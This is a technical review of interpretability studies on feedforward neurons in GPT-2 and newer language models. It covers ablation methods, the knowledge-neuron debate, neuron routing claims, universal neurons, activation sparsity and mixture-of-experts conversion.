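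Var(a) + (mean of a − c)²

so the average activation gives the smallest change of any constant. N2928 has an average activation of 0.79. If its standard deviation is 0.4, which is an assumption, the typical change in activation is 0.89 for zero ablation and 0.40 for mean ablation. Resampling, which uses the neuron's activation from another randomly chosen token, gives 0.57. Zero ablation is therefore mostly a test of removing a nearly constant vector that the rest of the model may rely on, and says less about the neuron's response to different tokens.

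Mean ablation has its own problem when an activation has two separate peaks. If a neuron is usually near 0 or 2, an average of 0.4 is a state it almost never has. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* proposes using the most common value, or peak, instead. In this study from 2024, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama removed random sets of attention neurons from four models and compared the methods. With half of them removed from Mistral 7B, the next-token accuracy was:

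| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 60.1% |
| Peak ablation | 51.3% |
| Mean ablation | 49.7% |
| Zero ablation | 48.0% |
| Resampling, three versions | 17.9% to 27.0% |

The ranking varied across models. In a vision transformer, zero, mean and peak ablation gave statistically indistinguishable results. Resampling did badly partly because its replacement values came from unusual inputs, such as random characters, rather than ordinary text. The results also may not carry over to feedforward neurons. Pochinkov and colleagues chose attention neurons because their values are mostly symmetric around zero, unlike GELU activations.

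To test a routing rule, it makes more sense to switch a neuron off with its activation from a token where it is naturally off, and on with its activation from a token where it is naturally on. This changes the bit without giving the neuron an unusual value. Peak ablation would probably leave a consensus neuron on and turn N2123 off, so it would change the pattern differently for different neurons. The method that causes the smallest drop in accuracy is therefore not necessarily the best one for this test.

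Forcing neurons on or off can still create unusual combinations. N2123 fires on only about 650 of the 129,513 tokens at level 7, so forcing it on for every token at that level mostly creates combinations that hardly ever occur. Setting all seven consensus neurons to zero creates a similar problem on ordinary tokens.

### Compensation by other components

Removing a neuron may have little effect because the neuron does little, or because other parts of the model make up for its absence. Pochinkov and colleagues note that redundancy is common in transformers, even those trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

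When a neuron in layer 11 is removed, only the final normalisation can adjust. Other neurons with similar output vectors can still make the removed neuron less important, even though their activations don't change. If five neurons all raise the probability of "the", removing one may leave the prediction almost unchanged.

The group removals suggest some redundancy of this kind. The changes in loss from removing the Core neurons, Differentiators and Specialists separately add up to 0.012, but removing all twenty neurons together raises the loss by 0.020. Some of the difference could come from the normalisation and the conversion to probabilities, which are both nonlinear.

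After an ablation in an earlier layer, later attention heads and neurons can change their behaviour. To measure this, a researcher can run the ablation twice, once normally and once with all later activations fixed at their original values. The difference between the two effects is how much the later components add to the effect or cancel it. This comparison also separates the ablation's direct effect on the prediction from its effect on later processing, which a routing claim about an earlier layer would need to show.

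### The dispute over knowledge neurons

In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues proposed that certain feedforward neurons in the language model BERT store facts. They found these "knowledge neurons" with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the small changes in the correct answer's probability as a neuron's activation rises from zero to its actual value. Balogh argues that the neurons this method finds in GPT-2 Small's last layer route information instead of storing it.

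He applied the method to 20 factual prompts and kept the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of those 20 were among his 27 named neurons, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight neurons, including N2, N2460 and N2910, made the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts. Neurons that are important for almost every prompt are unlikely to store one particular fact, so this is reasonable evidence that those eight don't. It is weaker evidence that they do routing. As he acknowledges, the method selects influential neurons, so random neurons are too easy a comparison.

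Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the correct answer's probability by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose on 17 prompts, fell on one and barely changed on two. If those neurons had been supplying the facts, removing them should have lowered the probability. Balogh concludes that they push the output towards function words, and that removing them lets the facts gathered by attention reach the output.

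Another possible explanation is that the ranking included neurons with large negative scores. A positive score means the neuron's activation tends to raise the answer's probability, so removing neurons with large positive scores should usually lower it. If he ranked the scores by absolute value, many of the neurons he removed may have been lowering the answer's probability. A test of fact storage should remove only neurons with positive scores.

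A change in the model's confidence could also explain the result. The lists often include N1611 and N2910, which are both entropy neurons. If they were making the model less certain on these prompts, removing them would raise the probability of whichever token was already most likely, whether or not it was a fact. Running the same removals on prompts where the most likely answer is wrong or non-factual would test this, as would removing matched neurons that aren't on the lists.

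Balogh also copied the activations of the top 20 neurons between prompts for five pairs of countries and capitals. None of the facts transferred, and the source fact's probability changed by less than 0.02 percentage points. He treats this as an illustration, since five failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 45% (the 95% upper confidence limit). The changes in probability are more informative than the count, but they don't favour routing over storage. If the neurons control how the layer processes a token, copying their states should also change its output, and he reports only the source fact's probability.

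In a larger experiment, he tested whether the layer's remaining neurons, about 3,040, could produce facts by themselves. He used 160 prompts and added up the neurons' contributions, starting with the largest. The correct answer reached the top ten on only 18 prompts, mostly ones with few plausible answers, such as "300,000 km per" (second). For "France is", the neurons ranked "Paris" 6,092nd, while the full model ranked it fifth, which means that much of the information must already have been in the residual stream.

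All of these experiments concern the last layer, so facts could still come from feedforward layers in the middle of the model. Balogh cites work that found such layers promoting correct answers. He also claims that editing a model's feedforward weights changes its routing and not its stored facts, but he didn't edit any weights in the preprint to test this directly.

### A test that would be sufficient

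Editing the text can change a pattern without touching the model, but it also changes many other things. Balogh compared 15 pairs of sentences, such as "After the dog struggled the vet took off the muzzle" and the same sentence with "scratched" in place of "struggled". N2123's average response was almost identical, at 0.102 and 0.105, so the pairs didn't produce different states to compare. He also reports that verbs like "scratched" made a later word harder to predict by a median of 3.1 bits. But in his table of all 15 pairs, the median difference is only 0.3 bits, and only eight pairs differ in the reported direction (calculated).

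A stronger test would change the eight neurons directly. Suppose turning the seven consensus neurons off and N2123 on moves a token from near-linear processing to a large nonlinear correction. To test this, a researcher would find pairs of tokens that are the same word, one at level 7 and one at level 0, in articles not used to choose the neurons. Copying the eight activations from the level 0 token to the level 7 token would flip the pattern while leaving the rest of the layer unchanged. Copying them in the other direction would test whether the effect reverses.

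Copying all 3,072 activations provides a natural upper limit, because it gives the second token exactly the first token's layer output. The result for the eight neurons is then

share recovered = (effect of copying the eight) ÷ (effect of copying all 3,072)

For example, if copying the whole layer raised the average output norm from 70 to 190, and copying only the eight neurons raised it to 88, the eight neurons would recover 18/120, or 15%, of the difference. If the pattern controlled the processing, this share should be close to 100%. The same calculation works for changes in the probability of any group of tokens.

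The researcher has to make the prediction before the intervention, and it has to go beyond the layer's arithmetic. Flipping a set of neurons in layer 11 changes the layer's output by exactly the sum of (new activation − old activation) × output vector over those neurons, so predicting that change correctly doesn't test what the pattern does. A useful prediction would be about the next token. For example, for pattern 00010000, the researcher could first define the "function word correction" as an average shift in next-token probabilities, measured on other articles, and then predict that turning N2821 off will remove most of that shift.

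The most important control is to repeat the copying with perhaps 1,000 sets of matched neurons, each neuron chosen to have a similar firing rate, typical activation and output vector length to one of the eight. If many of these sets recover as much as the real eight, the result comes from the size of the change, not the pattern. Reporting absolute as well as average changes in loss would catch effects that cancel out, and fixing the final normalisation would separate changes in confidence from changes in ranking.

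The effect should also be specific. Tang and colleagues and Kargaran and colleagues often found nonspecific effects when they removed language neurons. If turning off N2821 shifted predictions just as much under other patterns, the rule's IF condition would add nothing.

Balogh's gated version of GPT-2 Medium can serve as a positive control because it has a real switch that sends each token to either the original layer or a linear map. Reversing that switch should recover 100% of the difference between the two paths, while reversing an unconnected bit should recover none. If the test doesn't distinguish the switch from the unconnected bit, its result for GPT-2 Small's eight neurons would be uninformative.

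Even a perfect score in layer 11 would show only that the eight neurons directly produce most of the difference in output, since they can't redirect anything else in their layer. To find routing in the ordinary sense, the researcher would have to test an earlier layer, where switching a few neurons could change which later neurons fire. The researcher would predict those changes, then check whether the effect on the next token mostly disappears when the later activations are held fixed.

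## Repeating the analysis in other layers and models

Even a perfect result in the copying test would apply to only eight neurons in one layer of one trained network. Balogh searched the rest of GPT-2 Small for similar neurons twice, in March and in April, and got different results. He also tested two larger GPT-2 models, but his method could hardly have found any.

### The March survey

The March survey uses 500,000 tokens and again sorts them by residual norm. In each layer, Balogh looked for an exception neuron and for consensus neurons that are usually on but rarely fire at the same time as it. He also looked for gateway neurons like N2821, which are on in most of the 20 most enriched bit patterns.

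| Layer | Exception neuron, firing rate | Consensus neurons | Exclusivity | Exclusivity if independent (arithmetic) | Gateway neuron, patterns out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | N2053, 9% | 1 | 94% | 91–92% | none |
| 1 | none | none | – | – | N2882, 19 |
| 2 | none | none | – | – | N2380, 20 |
| 3 | none | none | – | – | N746, 17 |
| 4 to 6 | none | none | – | – | none |
| 7 | N1990, 8% | 1 | 99% | 92–93% | N690, 15 |
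| 8 | N589, 27% | 3 | about 85% | 74–79% | N2406, 15 |
| 9 | N1999, 15% | none | – | – | N2523, 15 |
| 10 | N1858, 20% | 3 | about 85% | 80–83% | none |
| 11 | N2123, 10% | 7 | 93–98% | 89–90% | N2821, 15 |

The calculated column assumes that each consensus neuron fires on 50% to 90% of tokens, except in layer 11, where the actual rates are available.

Balogh describes three phases: single gateways in the early layers, diffuse processing in layers 4 to 6, and a consensus structure that grows from one neuron to seven across layers 7 to 11. The growth is uneven, since layer 9 has no consensus neurons. His text also puts layer 10 among the layers without a clear consensus group, though his table lists three consensus neurons there. He counts six layers with consensus structure, but the table lists consensus neurons in only five.

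Some entries in the table are weak evidence. Layer 10's exclusivity is only slightly above what unrelated neurons would produce. Layers 0 and 7 have one consensus neuron each, and so only two consensus levels, which means a gradient that "falls at every step" there is a single comparison. The table also marks layer 9 as having such a gradient, although that layer has no consensus neurons to define the levels.

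The sharpest on/off opposition in the survey may be in layer 7 rather than in layer 11, the last layer. The layer 7 pair has an exclusivity of 99%, which implies by arithmetic that the consensus neuron fires on only about 10% of the tokens where N1990 fires. The lowest such rate in layer 11 is 15%, for N1831.

Unrelated neurons can produce the same counts as the gateways in layers 1 to 3, as they can for N2821. A layer may lack a gateway only because all eight neurons shift in the same direction. The comparison with random sets of neurons covers only layer 11, so we don't know how often this kind of search would find an exception neuron or a gateway by chance.

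### The April survey

In April, Balogh reported that no earlier layer has structure comparable to layer 11's, a pattern he calls "terminal crystallization". Using 102,400 tokens, he looked for neurons that fire together with the exception neuron. He measured Jaccard similarity (one minus exclusivity) and enrichment, which here means how much more often a neuron fires when the exception neuron is active.

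| Layers | Exception neuron's firing rate | Highest Jaccard similarity | Highest enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 6–15% | 0.06–0.16 | 1.06–1.17 |
| 4 to 6 | 12–15% | 0.13–0.18 | 1.11–1.21 |
| 7 to 9 | 25–36% | 0.26–0.36 | 1.06–1.09 |
| 10 | 38.5% | 0.384 | 1.05 |
| 11, automatic search | 10.9% | 0.123 | 1.15 |
| 11, known neurons | 11.3% | 0.998 | 2.0 |

The automatic search also fails in layer 11, where its highest similarity is 0.123, lower than in layer 10. Balogh had already found his 27 neurons in layer 11 by other means, so the search's failure in other layers doesn't show that they lack the structure.

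The similarities also almost exactly match the exception neuron's firing rate. In layer 10, the neuron fires on 38.5% of tokens and the similarity is 0.384; in layers 7 to 9, the ranges are 25–36% and 0.26–0.36. Comparing the exception neuron, over all tokens, with a neuron that is nearly always on would give this result. If the exception neuron fires on a share p of tokens and its partner fires on all of them, then both fire on a share p and at least one fires on every token, so the similarity is p. The survey may therefore have measured little more than how often each exception neuron fires.

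The 0.998 figure, by contrast, seems to come only from tokens where N2123 is strongly active. The same restriction would give a value near 1 in any layer with a neuron that is almost always on. The choice of tokens could therefore explain the entire gap between 0.384 and 0.998, which Balogh calls qualitative.

The enrichment of 2.0 is also hard to trace. The highest value in the preprint's table of individual neurons is 1.41, for N2123 itself. The next highest is 1.33, which is not much higher than the 1.21 found in one of the middle layers.

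The two surveys also differ in what they count as structure. In March, a layer qualified if a rarely firing neuron and some usually-on neurons tended not to fire on the same tokens. The April survey required a group of neurons that fire together with the exception neuron, so a layer could easily pass the first test and fail the second. The firing rule also changed between the preprints, which may be why layer 10's exception neuron fires on 20% of tokens in one survey and 38.5% in the other. The April survey doesn't name its neurons, so the two figures may also come from different neurons.

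Balogh writes that he repeated the full characterisation at all twelve layers, but he also lists as a limitation that he only sketched layers 7 and 10. To settle the question, he would need to check first that the procedure finds the known neurons in layer 11, then use the same selection rule, firing rule and set of tokens in every layer.

He also used the tuned lens, a method from Belrose and colleagues, to measure how well the model could predict the next token after each layer. The lens converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into a prediction using a small trained correction. Its top prediction was correct for 19.0% of tokens after layer 6, 34.9% after layer 9 and 39.0% after layer 11. Accuracy rose by more than 5 percentage points in each of layers 7 to 9 but by only 1.7 in layer 11. These results support dividing the network into stages, but they reflect whole blocks,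 including attention, and don't show whether any neurons act as switches.

### The tests in GPT-2 Medium and Large

GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each, and GPT-2 Large has 36 layers with 5,120 each. Balogh reports that the pattern of a single exception neuron does not replicate in either model. But he acknowledges in an appendix that he tested the neurons with the same numbers as N2123 and the seven consensus neurons in GPT-2 Small. The numbering within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two neurons along with their weights leaves the layer's output unchanged. Unit 2123 in Medium is therefore no more related to N2123 in Small than any other unit is.

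The "level" in the next table is how many of the seven reused units fire.

| Level | Medium, layer 11: share of tokens | Unit 2123 fires | Output norm | Large, layer 35: share of tokens | Unit 2123 fires | Output norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 1.7% | 25.6 | 57.6% | 1.6% | 40.8 |
| 1 | 35.1% | 1.9% | 25.3 | 33.9% | 3.0% | 43.7 |
| 2 | 6.2% | 2.7% | 26.9 | 7.5% | 5.4% | 46.6 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.2% | 27.7 | 1.0% | 10.1% | 47.0 |
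| 4 | – | – | – | 0.1% | 8.3% | 48.8 |

The seven units fire on about 7% of tokens on average in both models (arithmetic), compared with 74.5% for the consensus neurons in GPT-2 Small. No token reaches level 5. In Medium, the levels are about as common as they would be if seven neurons each fired independently on 7% of tokens, which would put 60%, 32%, 7% and 1% of tokens at levels 0 to 3. Arbitrarily chosen units should behave this way, so the result isn't evidence against a consensus structure made of other neurons.

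The trend in Large runs opposite to the one in Small. In Small, the exception neuron fires less and the output shrinks as more consensus neurons fire, but in Large both mostly rise. Balogh instead describes the result for Large as a mild gradient, far weaker than the one in Small. The highest level contains only 168 tokens, so the last row is noisy.

The choice of layer is a further problem in Medium. Layer 11 is the last of twelve layers in GPT-2 Small but the twelfth of 24 in Medium. If the structure depends on being at the end of the network, Medium's layer 23 is the one to test. The table does cover Large's last layer, but the main text discusses layer 11, where the top neurons' activations had correlations above 0.98 with each other.

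A proper test would repeat the whole selection in each model's final layer, starting with a new linear fit, and measure the consensus gradient on articles not used for the selection. We have no reason to expect a larger model to have exactly seven consensus neurons, so it would be fairer to select neurons by a cutoff chosen in advance, such as a shift of 50 percentage points, than to select a fixed number. Running the same procedure in every layer would show whether the final layer stands out.

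### Whether depth or width explains the structure

Balogh predicts that deeper models will have equivalent structure in their final feedforward layer, because that layer is the last opportunity to adjust the model's output. He lists this prediction as untested.

In March, Balogh raised a rival explanation, which he calls the capacity hypothesis. A layer with only 3,072 neurons may have to switch sharply because it is too narrow for a smoother solution. If so, the switching would fade in wider layers, and we could infer little about large models from on/off routing in small ones. Balogh considers the results for Medium and Large consistent with this hypothesis, but they can't support it because they come from arbitrary neurons.

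The hypothesis has two weaknesses even before anyone tests it. First, all twelve layers of GPT-2 Small have the same width, so width alone can't explain why some would have the structure and others wouldn't. Second, it isn't obvious that the wider layers of GPT-2 Large have spare capacity. They have 5,120 neurons each, but they must also handle a larger residual stream, with 1,280 dimensions instead of 768, so the ratio is still four neurons per dimension.

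The two explanations make different predictions. A gradient that weakens from Small to Large in the models' final layers would favour the capacity hypothesis, though the models also differ in depth, while equally steep gradients would count against it. Balogh suggests testing narrower versions of GPT-2 and larger models with some of their neurons pruned. The cleanest test would be to train several models with the same depth and different widths.

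### Neurons that recur across training runs

Before comparing models of different sizes, one can check whether retraining the same model produces the same neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared five versions of GPT-2 Small trained from different random starting weights, and did the same for GPT-2 Medium. To match neurons across models, it took each neuron in one model and found the neuron in each of the others whose activations had the highest correlation with its own over 100 million tokens.

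The best match among tens of thousands of neurons will have a high correlation partly by chance. The study therefore repeated the search after replacing each layer's neurons with random mixtures of them, and used the best correlation found that way as a baseline. Subtracting the baseline from a neuron's average best correlation gives its excess correlation. For example, a neuron with an average best correlation of 0.80 and a baseline of 0.25 has an excess correlation of 0.55. The study counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

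By this standard, 4.16% of neurons in GPT-2 Small were universal, compared with about 1.3% in GPT-2 Medium and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. Model size may explain the difference between the two GPT-2 models, but not the low share in Pythia-160M, which is also small. The share also depends on the cutoff. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, measured five versions of GPT-2 Small three-quarters of the way through training and found that 11.3% of neurons passed a cutoff of 0.4, 5.7% passed 0.5 and 2.4% passed 0.6.

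Because these shares are low, a given neuron is unlikely by default to have an exact counterpart. Universal neurons tend to have large weights and a negative bias, and their pre-activations are usually negative with occasional very high values. N2123 seems to fit this profile better than the consensus neurons do. Non-universal neurons usually have pre-activations close to a normal distribution, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that neurons in general behave like switches.

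Nandan and colleagues also followed the neurons through training. In layers 10 and 11, more than 90% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. They report that zeroing all the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others had a minimal effect. They probably zeroed only a sample of the others, since these make up 94% of GPT-2 Small's neurons and deleting layer 11 alone raises perplexity by 16.9%.

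Other neurons can be much less stable. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) describes a set of 7,373 neurons whose membership kept changing after the model's behaviour had settled. It also cites a study of 906 facts in OLMo-7B, in which the top 1% of neurons overlapped by at most 10.2% between checkpoints tens of thousands of training steps apart. A second model could therefore be doing the same thing as the first even if we don't find the same neurons in it.

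Researchers can also test for replication by looking for neurons with similar effects on the output. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* examined weights instead of activations and found an entropy neuron in the last layer of a retrained GPT-2 Medium (unit 945 of layer 23) and another in a retrained GPT-2 Small. N2123 is also an entropy neuron, so this is some evidence that part of the structure Balogh describes recurs at the end of other models.

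The same study also found that in all five versions of GPT-2 Medium, neurons that raise the scores of a related set of tokens became more common from about the middle of the network, and neurons that lower such scores outnumbered them near the very end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters had largely the same pattern. Although these results don't involve on/off patterns, they make Balogh's prediction about final layers more plausible.

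It also complicates one of his labels, because the neurons that lower the scores of a set of tokens fire far more often when the next token is in that set. They seem to make the model less confident in a plausible guess rather than suppress wrong candidates.

The obvious next test of the routing account is to repeat the analysis on the five versions of GPT-2 Small, whose weights are public. A researcher could run the full selection procedure in layer 11 of each version and compare the gradients. In a second test, they could find the neurons whose activations best match N2123 and each consensus neuron, then measure the gradient with those matches. If the first test succeeded and the second failed, the relationship between the neurons would be reproducible even though the individual neurons are not.

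### Activation sparsity in current models

GPT-2's plain GELU layers are no longer typical. According to *Prox* (2026), SwiGLU is the most widely used gated design in modern language models, including Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral. Whether on/off patterns could describe such models depends partly on their activation sparsity. Activation sparsity means that many intermediate values tend to be zero or near zero, and which ones are varies with the input.

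*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* uses "activation sparsity" to mean the share of activations *above* zero, so a high sparsity in that paper means the neuron is often on.

In a ReLU layer, the neurons that are off are those with zero activation, so they can be counted directly. In Geva and colleagues' 2020 model, 50% to 90% of activations were zero on a typical input. In the 2024 paper *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion*, Szatkowski, Wójcik and colleagues replaced GELU with ReLU in GPT-2 Small and briefly retrained it. On average, 79% of its activations were then zero, leaving about 645 of the 3,072 neurons in a layer active. Adding a penalty on activity raised the share of zeros to as much as 94%, leaving about 184 neurons active. The number of active neurons varied considerably between tokens and layers.

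GELU and SiLU produce almost no exact zeros, so counting zeros would give a sparsity of about zero. One alternative is to measure how many values can be removed before the model gets worse. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) keep the largest values, ignoring sign, until they make up a chosen fraction p of the total absolute value, and set the rest to zero. For example, the absolute values of (5, −3, 1, 0.6, −0.4) add up to 10. With p = 0.8, the method keeps 5 and −3 and removes the other three, for a sparsity of 60%.

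They define a model's critical sparsity as the highest share of zeros at which it keeps at least 99% of its accuracy. They measured it on nine sets of tasks for Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen2.5. Critical sparsity was generally higher in larger models and varied considerably from task to task. Within a gated layer, it was highest for the product of gate and signal.

Tolerance for zeros can come from redundancy, so that result doesn't by itself favour on/off descriptions of large models or count against the capacity hypothesis. About as much could be removed from the layer's raw input as from its gate values, except perhaps in models above roughly 30 billion parameters, even though the input hasn't passed through the layer's gate and has nothing in it that switches on or off. Szatkowski and colleagues also find that activations in larger models use a smaller share of the available dimensions,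 which fits the redundancy explanation.

The method also leaves the surviving values at full precision. A bit pattern goes further and treats them all as equal. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) provides some evidence on that step from models with 9 million and 30 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Suppressing large positive gate values in trained SwiGLU models made them worse, so these models did use the difference between moderate and large positive values. Models trained from the start with a gate that limits large values did about as well as SwiGLU, with differences near 0.1% in opposite directions at the two sizes, so a network can learn to work without very large gate values.

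Neurons that are usually on may also be rarer in these models. In their work on language neurons, Tang and colleagues found that 95% of the neurons in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 had an activation above zero on fewer than 51.5% of tokens. GPT-2 Small's consensus neurons fire on 57% to 87% of tokens, which would put them among the most active 5% in that model. The comparison is rough because the text and the firing rule differ, but a search for consensus neurons in such a model would have few candidates.

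### Near zero and negative are different states

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) points out that a gated neuron can add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. The table applies three possible firing rules to made-up values. The activation is the gate value times the signal, with SiLU as the gate function.

| Gate input | Signal | Activation | Gate input above 0 | Activation above 0.1 | Absolute activation above 0.1 |
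|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | on | on | on |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | on | off | on |
| −1 | 3 | −0.81 | off | off | on |
| −1 | −3 | 0.81 | off | on | on |
| −6 | 3 | −0.04 | off | off | off |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | on | off | off |

The March rule counts a neuron as on when its activation is above 0.1, so it treats −5.28, a large subtraction, the same as −0.04, which is almost nothing. This error is small in GPT-2, but in a gated layer the signal can make a negative activation as large in magnitude as a positive one.

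A deeper problem is that the rule can give different bit patterns for two networks that compute exactly the same function. Reversing the signs of a neuron's signal weights and its output vector leaves its contribution unchanged but reverses the sign of its activation. The gate rule and the absolute rule don't have this problem, but neither shows whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector.

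A slightly closed gate can also still affect the output. With a gate input of −1, SiLU returns −0.27, which can make a noticeable contribution when multiplied by a strong signal. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* provides causal evidence that models use this negative range. Clamping only the negative pre-activations of certain neurons harmed perplexity and grammar far more than doing the same to control neurons.

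Anyone repeating the routing analysis in a SwiGLU model should therefore record whether each neuron is near zero, adding its output vector or subtracting it. The cutoff for "near zero" should apply to the absolute activation times the length of the output vector, since that is the size of the neuron's contribution. With three states per neuron, eight neurons would have 6,561 possible patterns instead of 256, so the analysis would need more text or fewer neurons.

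## Other ways to find conditional computation in the same layer

An analysis of only eight neurons omits more than 99% of the neurons in a GPT-2 Small layer, however many states each neuron can have. Other methods cover more of the layer and address much the same question of whether it does conditional computation, in which the input determines which parts of the network do the computation. These methods analyse groups of neurons, features learned by a second network, or single neurons in a circuit traced for one behaviour.

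### Splitting a layer into experts

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small feedforward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The others are not run for that token, so the layer computes conditionally by design. *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) converted ordinary ("dense") layers into this form without changing the neurons' weights.

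They first divided each layer's neurons into groups of 32. One version groups neurons with similar input vectors. The other builds a graph in which the connection between neurons n and m has the strength

c(n, m) = Σ a_n(x) · a_m(x)

summed over all inputs x on which both neurons are active. An algorithm then cuts the graph into equal groups with strong internal connections. A feedforward layer is a sum over neurons, so the outputs of all the groups still add up to the original output.

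They then trained a router, a small network that predicts from x how active each group will be. The converted layer runs only the groups with the highest predicted activity. Leaving out a group is the same as setting its neurons to zero at that token, so if the model still works, those neurons weren't necessary there. This is causal evidence about which neurons are necessary at each token, but the router was added to the model and only predicts the neurons' activity.

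The tests used T5 models, which have ReLU neurons, after fine-tuning on each task. The converted models kept over 95% of their original performance while using 10% to 30% of their feedforward parameters. The table gives accuracy for T5-Large with 20% of its neurons running, on sentiment (SST-2), inference between sentences (MNLI) and reading comprehension (RACE).

| Grouping | How the model picks groups | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
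|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | runs all neurons | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Random | trained router | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Similar input vectors | trained router | 95.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
| Neurons that fire together | trained router | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Random | one neuron's input vector | 65.9 | 36.3 | 29.2 |
| Neurons that fire together | one neuron's input vector | 85.3 | 68.5 | 54.7 |

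Random groups with a trained router keep 92% to 98% of the original accuracy (arithmetic), and grouping neurons that fire together adds only 1.3 to 4.0 points. Most of the success therefore comes from having few neurons active at once and from the tasks tolerating the loss of some of them. This success isn't strong evidence that the layer consists of functional parts.

The last two rows are better evidence for real groups because each group's score depends on the input vector of one neuron picked at random from the group. A single neuron represents its group far better when the group's members fire together.

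The connection strength c(n, m) has the same base-rate problem as exclusivity. Suppose two unrelated neurons each fire on 90 of 100 tokens, with an activation of 1. They fire together on about 81 tokens, so their connection strength is about 81. Two neurons that fire with the same activation on the same 10 tokens, and on no others, have a strength of only 10. The method can therefore group neurons because they are usually on. In T5-Small, the router picked some groups for more than 80% of inputs and others for fewer than 10%.

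### Converting GELU and gated layers

Zhang and colleagues' method relies on the exact zeros that ReLU produces. BERT uses GELU, so before converting it they replaced GELU with ReLU and trained the model for 400 more steps. Szatkowski and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on about 1 billion tokens and trained the routers on up to 16 million more. Their routers predict the length of each group's output vector, and the layer runs every group whose predicted length is at least τ times the largest. If the predicted lengths are 10, 4 and 0.5 and τ is 0.1, the layer runs the first two groups. The number of groups it runs therefore varies from token to token.

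Performance collapsed when the model kept GELU and was converted before its activations were made sparser. It recovered when a penalty during fine-tuning pushed pre-activations below −10, where GELU's output is practically zero. This is a problem for anyone who wants to interpret GPT-2 Small as released, because the groups that work well belong to a retrained model, and the retraining encouraged the on/off behaviour the researcher would be looking for.

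*ExpertWeaver* (2026) builds the router for gated layers from the gate's existing weights instead of training one. It puts the neurons with the highest average absolute activation into a shared expert that always runs, then clusters the rest by their activation patterns. A similar rule in GPT-2 Small might put the consensus neurons in the shared expert, which would treat them as a constant part of the layer instead of as switches.

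### A sparse copy doesn't prove that the layer switches

One can also train a new mixture-of-experts layer to imitate a dense one. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) does this for the middle feedforward layers of Pythia-70M, Pythia-410M and a Gemma model with 270 million parameters. The copies had 10,000 or 100,000 experts of one neuron each, plus a small shared expert, and were trained on about 4 million token positions from WikiText-103. The mixture-of-experts copies reproduced the layer's output better than dense copies with the same number of active neurons, and in some cases matched a dense copy with eight times as many.

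The advantage almost disappeared when the inputs were random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. The sparse structure therefore depends on the layer's usual inputs, not just its weights.

Boix-Adsera also proves that a sparse mixture of experts can closely imitate even a purely linear function if every input combines only a few directions from a larger set and those directions are nearly perpendicular. This limits what such a copy can show about the original layer. In the simplest case, the input is always one of d perpendicular unit vectors and the function returns it unchanged. The sparse network then needs only one active neuron, while a dense network needs d.

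A layer that doesn't switch at all can therefore still have a good sparse copy. This matters for GPT-2, because a linear map approximates many of its layers well. A useful control would be to fit the same kind of sparse copy to the layer's best linear approximation. If that approximation is just as easy to copy, the sparsity comes from the inputs and has little to do with the layer's nonlinearity.

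### Perturbing a group of neurons

Grouping neurons is more useful for interpretation if each group has a recognisable function. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, looked for such functions with 576 yes-or-no tests: 529 distinguish two senses of a word, 39 distinguish true from false facts, and eight come from standard language tasks. For each test, they scored every neuron by how well its highest activation in a passage separates the two answers. They then checked whether the top 1% of neurons were concentrated in particular groups. The table gives the share of T5's groups that passed this check at p < 0.001.

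| T5 model and grouping | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained, MoEfication groups | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

If the check's assumptions held, only about 0.1% of random groups would pass. For word senses, a quarter of them pass, because the check treats the tests as independent but the same neurons score highly on many of the tests. Random groups in the trained model are therefore the fair baseline. MoEfication's groups pass more often than random ones, by 9 percentage points for word senses, 15 for facts and 11 for tasks.

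For the causal test, Zhang and colleagues ranked the groups in T5's last four layers by their neurons' scores on four language tasks, then added random noise to every neuron in the top groups. Perturbing 10% of the groups in those layers, or about 3% of all groups in the model, cut average accuracy by nearly 30%, to about the level of random guessing. Once more than 6% of neurons were perturbed, adding noise to whole groups did more damage than adding it to the same number of individually high-scoring neurons.

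The experiment shows that these groups matter to the tasks that identified them. It is less clear that they matter only to those tasks, because accuracy also fell on five tasks that weren't used to choose the groups. The groups may do something that most language tasks need. It would help to perturb other groups with similar activity, and to check whether the model still passes the word-sense and fact tests when the task groups are perturbed.

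They also tested Switch Transformer, which has a router from the start. They limited the router to experts linked to a task, or to an equal number of unlinked experts, and then fine-tuned the model. Average accuracy was 74.5% with the linked experts, 72.8% with the unlinked experts, and 73.2% with no restriction. The effect is small, perhaps because fine-tuning trained the remaining experts to do what the excluded ones had done.

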